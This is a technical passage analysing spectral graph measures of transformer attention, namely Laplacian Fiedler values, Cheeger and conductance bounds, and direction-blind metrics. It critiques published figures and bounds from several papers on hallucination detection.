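The mean of 0.547 for valid proofs is above this ceiling, and so are other published values. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) defines L as D − W and reports final-layer values for factual statements in three GPT-2 family models and three newer models. The last column of the table below gives the longest text whose ceiling allows each value.

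| Measurement | Reported λ2 | Longest text that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 family, final layer (Noël) | 0.76–0.78 | 2 tokens |
| Phi-3-mini, final layer (Noël) | 0.66 | 4 tokens |
| Llama 3.2 1B, final layer (Noël) | 0.76 | 2 tokens |
| Qwen2.5 7B, final layer (Noël) | 0.80 | 2 tokens |
| Phi-3, layer 2, active sentences (*Spectral Archaeology*) | 0.90 | 2 tokens |
| Llama 3.2 1B, final layer, valid proofs (*Geometry of Reason*) | 0.547 | 11 tokens |

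Even for a five-word sentence such as "Five is smaller than three", one of the false statements in Noël's tests, λ2 cannot exceed 0.625. The text of the same paper has λ2 rising above 0.90 at the output, which doesn't match its table either. The drop from 0.90 to 0.14 in *Spectral Archaeology* is larger than the full range possible for a causal model on three or more tokens.

These numbers must therefore come from a different formula or procedure than D − W with the usual symmetrisation. The best clue is in Noël's study of active and passive sentences. Its main text and an appendix both define L as D − W, but a few lines later the appendix states that the primary results use the random-walk Laplacian I − D⁻¹W. With this normalised form, a causal model's Fiedler value can reach 1. If the other studies used the same code, all the values in the table are possible.

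Omitting the factor of 1/2 in the symmetrisation would also double the upper bound and make every value in the table possible, but the appendix makes normalisation the more likely explanation.

The PyPI description of the released code, *Spectral Trust Framework*, also suggests that the Laplacian is not D − W. It gives typical Fiedler values of about 1.0 by default and about 2.0 with an option that removes self-loops. Removing self-loops would not change the Fiedler value of D − W, because they cancel in the subtraction. The default value is consistent with a normalised Laplacian on a graph with strong sinks, since the normalised Laplacian of a pure star has a Fiedler value of exactly 1.

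The figure of 2.0 is harder to explain. The eigenvalues of a normalised Laplacian add up to at most N, so λ2 cannot exceed N/(N − 1), which is 1.5 for three tokens and close to 1 for a long text. A star without self-loops has an eigenvalue of 2, but it is the largest one. The description may give the largest eigenvalue instead of λ2.

To save time on long texts, *Geometry of Reason* computes 50 extreme singular values from AᵀA and describes the result as preserving the exact metrics. This can't be true of λ2 in general. AᵀA is the identity matrix both when every token attends only to itself and when the tokens form a ring in which each attends only to the next, but the graph is disconnected in the first case and connected in the second. λ2 therefore can't be determined from AᵀA alone. A causal mask rules out the ring, but the paper gives no argument that the mask fixes the problem. The proofs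 in the main experiments are short enough for the full calculation, so the problem mostly affects the claims about long contexts.

Two groups of texts can still be compared under the same procedure, but the meaning of a λ2 value depends on that procedure. If a final layer of GPT-2 combined a sink with purely local attention, a λ2 of 0.77 under the normalised Laplacian would correspond to a sink share of 87%. Under the combinatorial Laplacian, D − W, the same layer would have a λ2 of about 0.43. A reader who mistook 0.77 for a combinatorial value might compare it with the maximum of 1 for uniform two-way attention and conclude that the tokens were mixing broadly.

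### Fiedler vectors of image-model heads

In image models, one can look at the Fiedler vector directly, as *Pruning as a Lens* does for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. The tokens are 256 square image patches and a CLS token that collects information about the whole image. DINOv2 has no causal mask, so the ceiling of about 0.5 does not apply.

For each head, the method applies the softmax, removes the row and column of the CLS token, symmetrises the rest and forms D − W. It then uses the eigenvectors with the second-, third- and fourth-smallest eigenvalues as the red, green and blue channels of an image. The head strongly connects patches with similar colours, either directly or through other patches.

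Some heads in early layers produce smooth colour gradients across the image. The paper calls them convolutional heads, after the networks that process images through small local windows. These gradients are the two-dimensional version of the chain, where attention between neighbours gives a Fiedler vector whose values change gradually. Other heads separate an object from its background or divide it into parts, which is closer to the two-block pattern. A few heads in the same layer have nearly identical maps, which the paper interprets as a sign of redundancy.

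A third type of head has an almost uniform map with a few isolated spikes. *Pruning as a Lens* calls these router heads and suggests that the spiking patches are hubs that collect and pass on information. Its test rescales each colour channel to run from 0 to 1 and requires at least 96% of the patch values to lie within 0.1 of the most common value, so about ten patches can be outliers. Most router heads are in the first two layers, but some deeper heads also pass the test very consistently. In the larger of the two models tested, one head in layer 7 passes on 98% of 50,000 images.

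If the Fiedler vector is concentrated on one patch, that patch must be among the most weakly attached in the graph, which suggests nearly the opposite of a hub. This is because λ2 is then about equal to the patch's degree, not counting self-attention, and by the cut bound λ2 is at most N/(N − 1) times the smallest degree in the graph. A real hub behaves like the centre of the star, whose entry is 0 in every eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1/2 and stands out only in the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

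Removing the CLS token could produce such spikes. A patch that gives most of its attention to CLS has little weight left for other patches once the CLS column is gone, even though it might be well connected in the full graph.

The paper's other evidence is mixed. Its researchers trained simple classifiers to name the object in an image from a single last-layer token, using images on which a last-layer head passed the router test. In the larger model, accuracy was 54.8% with the spiking patches and 47.7% with patches from the uniform part of the same maps. In the smaller model, the spiking patches did worse, at 37.7% against 41.2%. The spiking patches in the larger model seem to hold more information about the whole image, but this doesn't show that they pass it on through that head. A patch could store such information while exchanging little attention with its neighbours.

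When the researchers also masked the spiking patches and recomputed the maps, the outline of the object appeared, with more complex structure in deeper layers. Before the masking, a handful of loosely attached patches had determined the Fiedler vector and λ2 in these heads, and the connections among the other 250 or so patches had almost no influence on either.

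## Cheeger bounds and bottlenecks between tokens

Distinguishing the causes of a low λ2 requires a direct measure of how narrow the worst bottleneck is, usually conductance. The Cheeger inequality bounds how far λ2 and conductance can differ, but the bounds are wide.

### Conductance

Take a group of tokens S and call the remaining tokens R. As before, cut(S) is the total weight of the edges between them. The volume of a group, vol(S), is the sum of its tokens' degrees, including self-attention. The conductance of the cut is

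φ(S) = cut(S) / min(vol(S), vol(R))

The conductance φ of the whole graph is the smallest φ(S) over all ways of splitting the tokens. It lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 if the graph is disconnected.

In the two-block pattern, every token has degree 1 and places a share ε of its attention on the other block. With ten tokens and ε = 0.05, the cut between the blocks has weight 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 and each block has volume 5. The conductance of this cut is 0.25 / 5 = 0.05, which equals ε.

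Dividing by volume changes which tokens count as cut off. A single token with very few connections can keep the λ2 of D − W low, as the spiking image patches did. Its conductance is low only if it also attends mostly to itself, because otherwise most of its degree, though small, comes from edges that cross the cut.

### The inequality for the normalised Laplacian

If λ2 is the Fiedler value of the normalised Laplacian, then

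φ²/2 ≤ λ2 ≤ 2φ

*Nordhaus-Gaddum upper bounds for graph connectivity parameters* (2026) gives the Cheeger bound in this form for ordinary graphs. The bound is named after Jeff Cheeger, whose original 1970 result was about smooth curved spaces.

The right half takes only a few lines to prove. For the normalised Laplacian, λ2 is the smallest value of

Σ_{i<j} W_ij (x_i − x_j)² / Σ_i d_i x_i²

over all nonzero choices of x with Σ d_i x_i = 0. Give every token in S the number 1/vol(S) and every token in R the number −1/vol(R). The condition holds, because the two groups contribute 1 and −1. Only edges across the cut add to the numerator, and the ratio simplifies to

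cut(S) × (1/vol(S) + 1/vol(R))

This is at most 2φ(S). Since λ2 is the minimum, it is at most 2φ(S) for every cut, including the worst one.

The left half is harder to prove because the proof has to construct a good cut from the eigenvector. It sorts the tokens by their values x_i in the minimising solution and considers a cut at each of the N − 1 gaps in the sorted list. At least one of these cuts, called sweep cuts, has conductance at most √(2λ2).

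To see why, shift x so that the positive tokens and the negative tokens each hold at most half of the total volume. Keep only one of the two sides and set all other numbers to 0. For at least one choice of side, the resulting nonnegative numbers y still have a ratio of at most λ2. Now consider the sum

T = Σ_{i<j} W_ij |y_i² − y_j²|

Each edge contributes to T at every gap it spans, so T also equals the sum over all gaps of the cut's weight times the drop in y² at that gap. If φ* is the lowest conductance among the sweep cuts, T is therefore at least φ* × Σ d_i y_i². Since y_i² − y_j² = (y_i − y_j)(y_i + y_j), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that T is at most √(2λ2) × Σ d_i y_i². Together, the two bounds give φ* ≤ √(2λ2).

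*A Cheeger Inequality for Hypergraphs and Its Applications* (2026) works through the same summation for hypergraphs, in which an edge can join more than two nodes. It keeps a term that the sketch above drops and gets a slightly tighter bound, φ ≤ √(λ2(2 − λ2)).

In the two-block pattern, λ2 = 2ε and φ = ε, so the right half of the inequality holds with equality. The left half, ε²/2 ≤ 2ε, is loose. The right half also implies that no cut has a conductance below λ2/2 = ε, so the split between the blocks is the worst cut.

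### How far λ2 and conductance can differ

Other patterns sit elsewhere in the permitted range. The table uses texts of 1,000 tokens and the normalised Laplacian.

| Attention pattern | λ2 | Range the inequality allows for φ | Actual φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks, ε = 0.0000025 | 0.000005 | 0.0000025 to 0.003 | 0.0000025 |
| Every token reads only the previous one | 0.000005 | 0.0000025 to 0.003 | 0.001 |
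| 52% of attention on the first token, the rest local | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Every token reads only the first | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |

The first two patterns have the same λ2, but the conductance of the chain is about 400 times that of the blocks, because the chain's λ2 scales with the inverse square of its length and its conductance only with the inverse of its length. Cutting the chain in the middle severs one edge of weight 1/2 and leaves a volume of about 500 on each side.

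*Spectral Archaeology* treats the drop in λ2 from 0.90 to 0.14 in layer 2 of Phi-3 as a collapse in connectivity. If the values come from a normalised Laplacian, 0.90 implies a conductance of at least 0.45, and 0.14 implies one between 0.07 and 0.53. These bounds also hold for averages over sentences, because the square root is concave. A conductance of 0.5 would fit both values, so the drop in λ2 doesn't prove that conductance fell, though it probably did.

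The inequality is more useful for ruling out bottlenecks. If the normalised λ2 is 0.8, every cut has a conductance of at least 0.4. The tokens may still exchange little information, since a head that reads only the first token has the highest conductance possible.

### The version for D − W and its missing degree

For the combinatorial Laplacian, the matching measure divides the weight of a cut by the number of tokens on the smaller side. Let h be the minimum of cut(S)/|S| over all groups of at most half the tokens. Then

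λ2/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2 · d_max · λ2)

where d_max is the largest degree in the graph. The left half follows from the cut bound λ2 ≤ N × cut(S)/(s(N − s)), because N/(N − s) is at most 2 when s is at most N/2. *Graph conductance, synchronization, and a new local bottleneck measure* (2025) gives both halves, including the degree factor.

The appendix of *Geometry of Reason* instead gives h ≤ √(2λ2), with weighted cuts and no d_max. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026), a study of faulty tool calls, gives the same formula. This bound can't hold for weighted graphs in general. Multiplying every weight by a constant k multiplies both h and λ2 by k but multiplies √(2λ2) only by √k, so a large enough k breaks the inequality. For example, two nodes joined by an edge of weight 9 have h = 9 and λ2 = 18, but √(2λ2) = 6. Including the factor d_max fixes the bound because d_max is also multiplied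 by k.

*Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2026), a survey of graph neural networks, makes the same error of pairing cut(S)/|S| with √(2λ2). In a complete graph of ten nodes with edges of weight 1, h is 5, which exceeds the supposed upper bound of about 4.5 with the combinatorial λ2 and 1.5 with the normalised one. Inconsistent notation may partly explain the error. *Graph conductance, synchronization, and a new local bottleneck measure* reports that researchers have used h_G both for the version that divides by the number of nodes and for the one that divides by volume.

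Restoring d_max makes the bound correct but nearly useless for a head with an attention sink. If every token attends only to the first, the first token's degree is close to N/2. For 1,000 tokens, the upper bound on h is then about 22, while h is actually 0.5. If every later token gives a share p of its attention to the sink and the rest stays local, the bound is about p√(N/2). This grows with the length of the text, but in a causal model h stays at 1/2 or below because of the limit on the last token's edges.

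Attention matrices do have a property that allows a better bound: every row sums to 1, however large the column sums are. In the sweep argument, d_max comes from the factor y_i + y_j. If i is the token that reads and j the token it reads from, this factor is at most 2y_i + |y_i − y_j|. The main term then involves only the attention that i pays out, which totals 1 even if i is a sink. Carrying this through gives

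h ≤ √(2λ2) + λ2

for any attention matrix, with no degree factor. Noël's formula is therefore nearly right for unscaled attention graphs, for a reason that neither paper gives. The conclusion that *Geometry of Reason* draws from the theorem, that a high λ2 rules out sparse cuts, needs only the left half anyway. If the code in fact computed a normalised Laplacian, the inequality to use is the one with φ.

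### Splitting a text into earlier and later tokens

A long text has too many cuts to check them all, so *Self-Attention as Transport* considers only temporal cuts, which put the first t tokens on one side and the remaining n − t on the other. It uses the bipartite graph of queries and keys. For temporal cuts, the cut weight and the volumes in this graph are exactly twice those in the symmetrised graph, so their ratio is the same in both.

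Under a causal mask, the weight of such a cut is the total attention c from tokens after the split to tokens before it. The earlier side has volume 2t + c, and the later side has volume 2(n − t) − c.

If every token reads itself and all earlier tokens evenly, the token at position i gives t/i of its attention to the first t tokens. Adding this up over the later tokens gives c = t × u, where u = 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/n. When the earlier side has the smaller volume,

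φ(S) = u / (2 + u)

In that case t is at most n/2, so u has at least n/2 terms, each at least 1/n, and is therefore at least 1/2. The conductance is then at least 0.5/2.5 = 1/5. A similar estimate covers cuts where the later side is smaller, so under uniform causal attention every temporal cut has conductance at least 1/5, whatever the sequence length.

The true minimum is higher. In long texts it approaches 0.364, at a split about 32% of the way through, where the two sides have equal volume. In short texts it can be a little lower, for example 0.294 with three tokens.

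In window attention, each token attends only to itself and the w − 1 tokens before it, so only the first w − 1 tokens after a split can attend across it. *Self-Attention as Transport* shows that the conductance is at most w/min(t, n − t), or 2w/n for a split in the middle. Adding up the attention weights that cross the split gives c = (w − 1)/2, so the actual conductance is about a quarter of that bound. With a window of 10 tokens and a text of 1,000, the middle split has a conductance of 0.0045, and doubling the length of the text halves the conductance.

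For other heads, when the later side has the smaller volume, a cut falls below the 1/5 mark if and only if the later tokens direct less than a third of their attention to the earlier ones.

### Real heads below 1/5

*Self-Attention as Transport* calculates every temporal cut for the heads of three small models, on up to 50 texts of at least 32 tokens from each of three hallucination benchmarks. It then counts how often a head's worst temporal cut is below 1/5.

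| Model | Benchmark | Heads below 1/5 | Mean conductance of the worst cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | HaluEval | 18% | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 | MedHallu | 19% | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 | TruthfulQA | 19% | 0.45 |
| Pythia-160M | HaluEval | 51% | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | MedHallu | 63% | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | TruthfulQA | 45% | 0.29 |
| Flan-T5 decoder | HaluEval | 80% | 0.11 |
| Flan-T5 decoder | MedHallu | 82% | 0.09 |

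Flan-T5 has no row for TruthfulQA because none of its decoder texts reached 32 tokens. The ordering of the three models still holds when the confidence intervals account for correlation between heads that process the same text.

The paper says the share below 1/5 describes how models encode position. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position, whereas Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which tend to favour nearby tokens. This difference could well be part of the explanation, but the paper has only one model for each scheme, and the two models differ in many other ways.

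Attention sinks are another possible explanation. If every later token gives the first token a share p of its attention, no temporal cut can have a conductance below p/(2 − p), however the remaining attention is distributed. A share of one third is enough to keep a head's conductance from falling below 1/5. GPT-2's average of about 0.45 is higher than the 0.364 that uniform attention reaches on long texts. A sink share of 62% with otherwise local attention would produce that average. So the 18–19% may consist largely of heads that lack a strong sink.

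The worst cut can also depend on a single token. If the last token puts more than two thirds of its attention on itself, cutting it off gives a conductance below 1/5. Cutting off the first token also gives a conductance below 1/5 if all later tokens together give it less than half a unit of attention, as happens in a head that mixes content broadly but puts little attention on the first token. The average position of the worst cut is between 35% and 66% of the way through the text, which suggests that many worst cuts are in the interior, though a fair number could still be at the ends.

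### Cuts that ignore word order

If a temporal cut has conductance below 1/5, so does the whole graph, but a graph can have conductance below 1/5 without any such temporal cut. Suppose that tokens in odd positions attend evenly to odd positions only, and tokens in even positions attend evenly to even positions only. The graph then has two disconnected pieces, so its conductance is 0. Yet in a long text, every temporal cut has almost the same conductance as under uniform attention, and none falls much below 0.364. The measured shares are therefore lower bounds on the share of heads with a bottleneck this severe.

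Finding the worst cut overall is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A text of 50 tokens has 49 temporal cuts but about 560 trillion ways to divide its tokens into two groups.

For its detection experiments, *Self-Attention as Transport* estimates conductance with a sweep along the second singular vectors. When conductance is computed on the raw weights, the best sweep cut has a conductance of at most 2√φ, where φ is the true conductance. If φ is 0.01, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2, and the possible ratio of the estimate to φ grows without limit as φ approaches 0. In the paper's tests on randomised attention matrices, the estimate was within a factor of two of φ.

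However, the paper runs the sweep on degree-normalised weights, which give the right conductance only if all tokens receive similar amounts of attention. This condition fails when there is a strong attention sink. In Pythia-160M, the conductance estimate and σ2, each averaged over all heads and layers for each text, had a correlation of −0.99. The Cheeger inequality is already proven and would allow a much looser relationship, so this correlation is not evidence for it, although the paper presents it as confirmation. The close match more likely results from the limited variety of attention patterns in one model and from computing both numbers from the same matrix.

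### Bottlenecks in selective heads

Many useful heads have bottlenecks because of the job they do. A head that attends only to the previous token has very low conductance on a long text, and a head that links words within a sentence should put little weight on edges between sentences. The layer can still carry information over long distances if other heads do so. For example, if half of a layer's heads attend only to the previous token and half attend only to the first, the averaged graph has a conductance of about 1/3.

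Low conductance means that attention stays within groups or neighbourhoods of tokens, which is close to how Bao and colleagues interpret a low λ2, as a sign of localised structure. *Self-Attention as Transport* says that neither low nor high conductance is wrong in itself, but it also describes low conductance as over-concentrated attention. This is misleading because the most concentrated pattern, with all attention on the first token, has a conductance of 1. Bao and colleagues remove the opening token, which makes sense here because a sink can hide a bottleneck between the other tokens.

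Some evidence in *Spectral Archaeology* also counts against treating low connectivity as a failure. In Qwen2.5-7B, λ2 is about 0.12 for ordinary English and about 0.70 for other languages. The paper calls the English pattern fragmented but acknowledges that accuracy measures largely miss such differences. In a single-sentence example, prompting a model to reason step by step gave the lowest λ2 of all the conditions, about 0.02, along with excellent predictions. The paper explains this by suggesting that written-out reasoning makes connectivity unnecessary. If so, a low λ2 doesn't show by itself that anything has gone wrong.

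An intervention in the same paper supports this. Noël added the average difference between active and passive sentences to the hidden states in layer 2. In Phi-3-mini, this restored 36% of the lost λ2 and lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.5%. Perplexity fell the most, by 26.8%, in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, although λ2 recovered by only 1.3%.

A better test would start from information that the model needs to move between tokens. If a prompt contains a passage followed by a question about it, one can set S to the passage's tokens and calculate φ(S) for every head, which requires no eigenvalues or search over cuts. A value near zero in every head of every layer would be a reason to doubt that the answer draws on the passage, though a low value in one head would be unremarkable.

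## What is lost when direction is dropped

Conductance counts the attention that crosses a cut in either direction. In an encoder, the same φ(S) can arise because question tokens attend to passage tokens or because passage tokens attend to question tokens, although the two serve different functions. λ2 and σ2 don't capture direction either. *Geometry of Reason* starts from a directed attention graph and then symmetrises it "to enable spectral analysis".

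Causal models give another reason to symmetrise, because the eigenvalues of their directed Laplacian I − A depend only on how much each token attends to itself. The causal mask makes I − A triangular, so its eigenvalues are 1 − A_ii. The matrix itself still keeps direction, and *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) uses it inside a transformer, in heads that can move each token towards the average of the tokens it attends to.

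### The orientation-blindness theorem

*Self-Attention as Transport* states the loss as a theorem about M, the attention matrix after division by the degrees of queries and keys. It first splits M in two:

M_sym = (M + Mᵀ)/2 and M_asym = (M − Mᵀ)/2

Transposing M swaps reader and source for every pair of tokens. This leaves M_sym unchanged and flips the sign of M_asym. The two parts are also orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up:

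‖M‖² = ‖M_sym‖² + ‖M_asym‖²

Here ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) applies the same split to the product of a head's query and key matrices, which determines the scores before the softmax. The symmetric part adds the same amount to the score from token i to token j as to the score from j to i, while the antisymmetric part adds amounts that are equal in size but opposite in sign.

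According to the theorem, any measure that depends only on the singular values of M, or only on the eigenvalues of M_sym, gives M and Mᵀ the same score. If M = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, then Mᵀ = VΣUᵀ, so both matrices have the same singular values. They also have the same M_sym. The paper describes this algebra as classical and presents its application to attention measures as new.

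Its example has two tokens. In M, the second token attends to the first with weight 1, and all other weights are 0. In Mᵀ, the first token attends to the second instead. Both matrices have the same singular values, 1 and 0, and the same symmetric part, whose eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2.

A further result limits how well any other measure can do. A measure F is L-Lipschitz if moving the matrix by a distance r changes F by at most L × r. The distance between M and Mᵀ is 2‖M_asym‖, so

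|F(M) − F(Mᵀ)| ≤ 2L‖M_asym‖

If a head is nearly symmetric, any measure with a moderate L gives the head and its reverse nearly the same score. In the two-token example, the scores of the head and its reverse can differ by at most √2 when L = 1. Subtracting the weights in the two directions and dividing by √2 reaches this limit, with scores of 0.71 and −0.71.

Softmax can't produce either matrix in this example, because each has a row of zeros and attention rows must sum to 1. For a real head A, the rows of Aᵀ sum to the attention each token receives, so Aᵀ is a possible attention matrix only if every token receives exactly 1 in total. Under a causal mask, the last token receives attention only from itself, so it would have to attend only to itself. The same argument then applies to the token before it, and so on. A causal head therefore stays valid when transposed only if every token attends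 only to itself. For causal models, the theorem compares each real head with a matrix that no head could produce.

### What a causal model loses

In a causal model, symmetrising loses no information. Earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so one of the two weights in each pair is always zero, and the attention of a later token i to an earlier token j is A_ij = 2W_ij. The Laplacian D − W also determines A. Doubling its off-diagonal weights gives each token's attention to earlier tokens, and subtracting their sum from 1 gives the token's attention to itself.

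The loss comes from keeping only the eigenvalues. They stay the same if the tokens are reordered, but in a causal model the order determines who reads whom. Two heads with four tokens show the effect:

- In a broadcasting head, tokens 2, 3 and 4 each put 1/3 of their attention on token 1 and the rest on themselves.
- In a collecting head, token 4 puts 1/3 of its attention on each of the other tokens, which attend only to themselves.

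Each graph has three edges of weight 1/6 that meet at one token, so D − W has eigenvalues 0, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 for both. If the tokens have values 0, 4, 8 and 12, the broadcasting head outputs 0, 2.7, 5.3 and 8, while the collecting head outputs 0, 4, 8 and 4. The broadcasting head sends one token's content to three others, whereas the collecting head gathers three tokens' content at the last position, where a language model predicts the next word.

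The eigenvectors do distinguish the two heads. For the eigenvalue 2/3, the eigenvector is proportional to (3, −1, −1, −1) in the broadcasting head and to (−1, −1, −1, 3) in the collecting head. A full set of eigenvalues and eigenvectors determines D − W, and therefore the whole causal attention matrix.

*Self-Attention as Transport* also proves that all transpose-invariant measures taken together lose only the distinction between M and Mᵀ. A causal mask already determines which of the two is correct. In a causal model, most of the information missing from λ2 is therefore lost by reducing a large matrix to one number, which is unrelated to the theorem.

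### What an encoder loses

Without a mask, symmetrising itself loses information. Suppose that in one head token 1 reads only token 2, token 2 reads only token 3, and token 3 reads only token 1. A second head reverses all three links, and in a third head every token splits its attention evenly between the other two. All three attention matrices are valid and have the same W, with weight 1/2 between every pair of tokens. But information travels round the ring one way in the first head, the other way in the second, and both ways in the third.

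An unmasked attention matrix A for n tokens has n(n − 1) free weights, because the last weight in each row follows from the others. Two such matrices with the same symmetrised matrix W differ by an antisymmetric matrix whose rows sum to zero, which has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 free entries. For 100 tokens, symmetrising therefore loses 4,851 of 9,900 free weights, or almost half. The lost part always consists of flows around loops, as in the ring. Two tokens have no such loops, so A can be recovered from W even without a mask.

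Trained encoders may have little of this kind of flow. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) finds that training on text in both directions pushes the attention weight matrices towards symmetry, whereas training to predict the next token makes them directional. It checks this in several model families, including ModernBERT, GPT, LLaMA 3 and Mistral.

These are learned parameters, and the attention matrices they produce can still be asymmetric. If the scores are exactly symmetric, the softmax divides the same exponential by a different row total Z_i for each reader, so

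Z_i A_ij = Z_j A_ji

A random walk that follows such attention weights has no net flow around any loop. Direction would then be strongest in decoders, where it can be recovered from the mask, and weaker in encoders, where symmetrising can lose it. Finding out how close real encoder heads come to having no net flow would require measuring their attention matrices.

### Which published measures are blind

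*Self-Attention as Transport* describes several hallucination detectors as blind to orientation, including LapEigvals. However, the eigenvalues that Binkowski and colleagues use in LapEigvals are the average attention each token receives minus its self-attention, and these change when A is transposed.

Transposing A replaces the attention each token receives with the attention it gives, which totals 1 for every token. The eigenvalue for token i then becomes 1/i − A_ii. In the earlier four-token sink head, where each later token splits its attention evenly between token 1 and itself, the eigenvalues change from −0.38, −0.33, −0.25 and 0 to 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.25. The eigenvalues would stay the same only if D were held fixed, but D is calculated from A and so changes with it.

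LapEigvals also separates the two heads. Its eigenvalues are −0.50, −0.44, −0.33 and 0 for the broadcasting head, and −0.67, −0.56, −0.33 and 0 for the collecting head.

Lookback Lens also depends on the direction of attention, contrary to the paper's claim. This detector compares how much each generated token attends to the prompt and to the answer so far. Prompt tokens cannot attend to the answer, so if the causal attention matrix were transposed, generated tokens would not attend to the prompt. By the formula in Binkowski and colleagues' paper on sinks, the ratio would then be 1 for every head.

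Some measures used to detect hallucinations do not change when the direction of attention is reversed. LLM-Check's attention score averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself, which transposing the attention matrix does not affect. The λ2 that Noël uses depends only on the symmetrised weights.

| Measure | What it depends on | Same after transposing? |
|---|---|---|
| λ2 of D − W | Symmetrised weights | Yes |
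| 1 − σ2 | Singular values of M | Yes |
| LLM-Check attention score | Self-attention | Yes |
| LapEigvals | Attention received, self-attention | No |
| Lookback ratio | Attention to prompt and to answer | No |

### The asymmetry coefficient G

To measure what symmetric methods leave out, *Self-Attention as Transport* introduces an asymmetry coefficient:

G = ‖M_asym‖ / ‖M‖

In practice it adds a small constant to the denominator. G is 0 for a symmetric matrix and would be 1 for a purely antisymmetric one, but no head reaches 1 because attention weights can't be negative.

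G measures the size of the asymmetry but not its sign. Transposing M reverses the sign of every entry of M_asym, and the norm squares those entries, so G is the same for M and Mᵀ and, by the theorem's standard, does not distinguish orientation.

G can be calculated from the two spectra that the theorem covers, but not from either one alone. The squared singular values of M add up to ‖M‖², and the squared eigenvalues of M_sym add up to ‖M_sym‖². The difference between these sums is ‖M_asym‖².

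In a causal head, G has a simpler meaning. Each weight below the diagonal contributes half its square to each part, which gives

G² = ½ × (off-diagonal share of ‖M‖²)

Under a causal mask, G cannot exceed 0.71 and measures only how much attention tokens give to other tokens rather than to themselves. The paper reports values of about 0.5 to 0.65 for Pythia, so roughly 50–85% of the squared attention weight lies off the diagonal.

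G can also depend strongly on text length. For the sink head, it is 0.26 with four tokens but 0.02 with 1,000, because dividing by attention received shrinks the sink's column. The paper proves that a sink keeps G above a fixed minimum at any length, but the proof assumes rows that sum to 1, so it applies to the raw attention weights and not to the degree-normalised matrix used to define G. With the raw weights, the same head has a G of about 0.5 on a long text.

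### What G adds in practice

*Self-Attention as Transport* tested G on 15 combinations of models and hallucination benchmarks. It ran ready-made true and false answers through each model and scored each answer by the standard deviation of G across all heads and layers. It computed AUROC controlling for answer length and using whichever sign of the score gives the higher value, so the figures cannot fall below 0.5.

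Most results were between 0.53 and 0.63, close to guessing. The exceptions were the Flan-T5 decoder, at 0.78, and Pythia-160M, at 0.82, both on the HaluEval benchmark. BERT's results were in the lower range, even though it was the only encoder-only model in the comparison and G could therefore reflect learned direction in it.

In the Flan-T5 decoder, G was lower for true answers and fell below 0.5 in the middle layers. The paper suggests that attention becomes more symmetric when the decoder gets the information it needs from the encoder's output. Under a causal mask, attention can become more symmetric only if tokens attend more to themselves, so the suggestion amounts to saying that decoder tokens attend to each other less when they can get their content from the encoder.

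In Pythia-160M the difference was reversed, with G about 0.025 higher for true answers in layers 4–10. One proposed explanation is that retrieving a fact means overriding the rotary embeddings' preference for nearby tokens. The later results count against this explanation. G scored only 0.54–0.65 on newer models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Llama 3.1 families, which also use rotary embeddings. Within the Pythia family, G was elevated only at 160 million parameters. The paper concludes that the result is specific to the Pythia-160M checkpoint.

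A second experiment tested whether adding G improves a classifier that already has σ2 and conductance features. The gain was statistically significant in 5 of the 15 combinations, more than would be likely by chance. The largest gain was 0.089, for Pythia-160M on MedHallu (confidence interval 0.013 to 0.126), but the average change was only 0.012.

The paper's claim that G helps precisely where directional failures are active doesn't fit these numbers well. The largest gain came where G alone scored 0.61, while adding G made the classifier slightly worse on the Flan-T5 decoder, where G alone scored 0.78. For Llama 3.1 8B on HaluEval, the paper attributes a gain of 0.025 to orientation information, but G cannot supply that because it is the same for M and Mᵀ. A better explanation is that G adds information about self-attention that the other features summarise poorly.

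### Chung's directed Laplacian

Graph theorists have Laplacians that take direction into account while keeping real eigenvalues. *Generating Directed Graphs with Dual Attention and Asymmetric Encoding* (2025) compares several, including one that Fan Chung introduced in 2005:

L = I − ½(Φ^(1/2) P Φ^(−1/2) + Φ^(−1/2) Pᵀ Φ^(1/2))

P contains the transition probabilities of a random walk on the graph, and the diagonal matrix Φ contains the share of time the walk spends at each node in the long run. An attention matrix can serve as P because its rows sum to 1. The walk then moves from each token to one of the tokens it attends to.

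This works directly in an encoder, because every attention weight is positive and the walker keeps returning to every token. Under a causal mask, the walker can only stay in place or move to earlier tokens, so it ends up at the first token and stays there. All other tokens have a long-run share of 0, so computing Φ^(−1/2) would require dividing by zero.

One way around this is to let the walker occasionally jump to a random token, as PageRank does. *Transformers over Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2022) lists a graph network, DiGCN, that builds a directed Laplacian from a PageRank matrix. With a jump probability of 15%, Chung's λ2 is 0.43 for the broadcasting head and 0.15 for the collecting head, which the ordinary Laplacian could not separate. The difference makes sense because repeating the broadcasting head brings every token to the value of token 1, whereas the collecting head never changes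 tokens 1 to 3. However, the collecting head's λ2 equals the jump probability exactly, so its value comes from the workaround.

Chung's Laplacian is still the same for the three-token ring and its reverse. The walker spends equal time at every token in both rings, so the formula reduces to I − W.

### The magnetic Laplacian

The magnetic Laplacian keeps the symmetrised weights and records direction as an angle. In the form given by *DTA-GT* (2026), with W for the symmetrised weights,

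L(q) = D − W ⊙ exp(iΘ), where Θ_uv = 2πq(A_uv − A_vu)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, i is the imaginary unit, and q sets how strongly direction counts. The matrix is Hermitian, meaning it equals its conjugate transpose, so its eigenvalues are real. Setting q = 0 gives the ordinary combinatorial Laplacian (*Transformers Meet Directed Graphs*, 2023).

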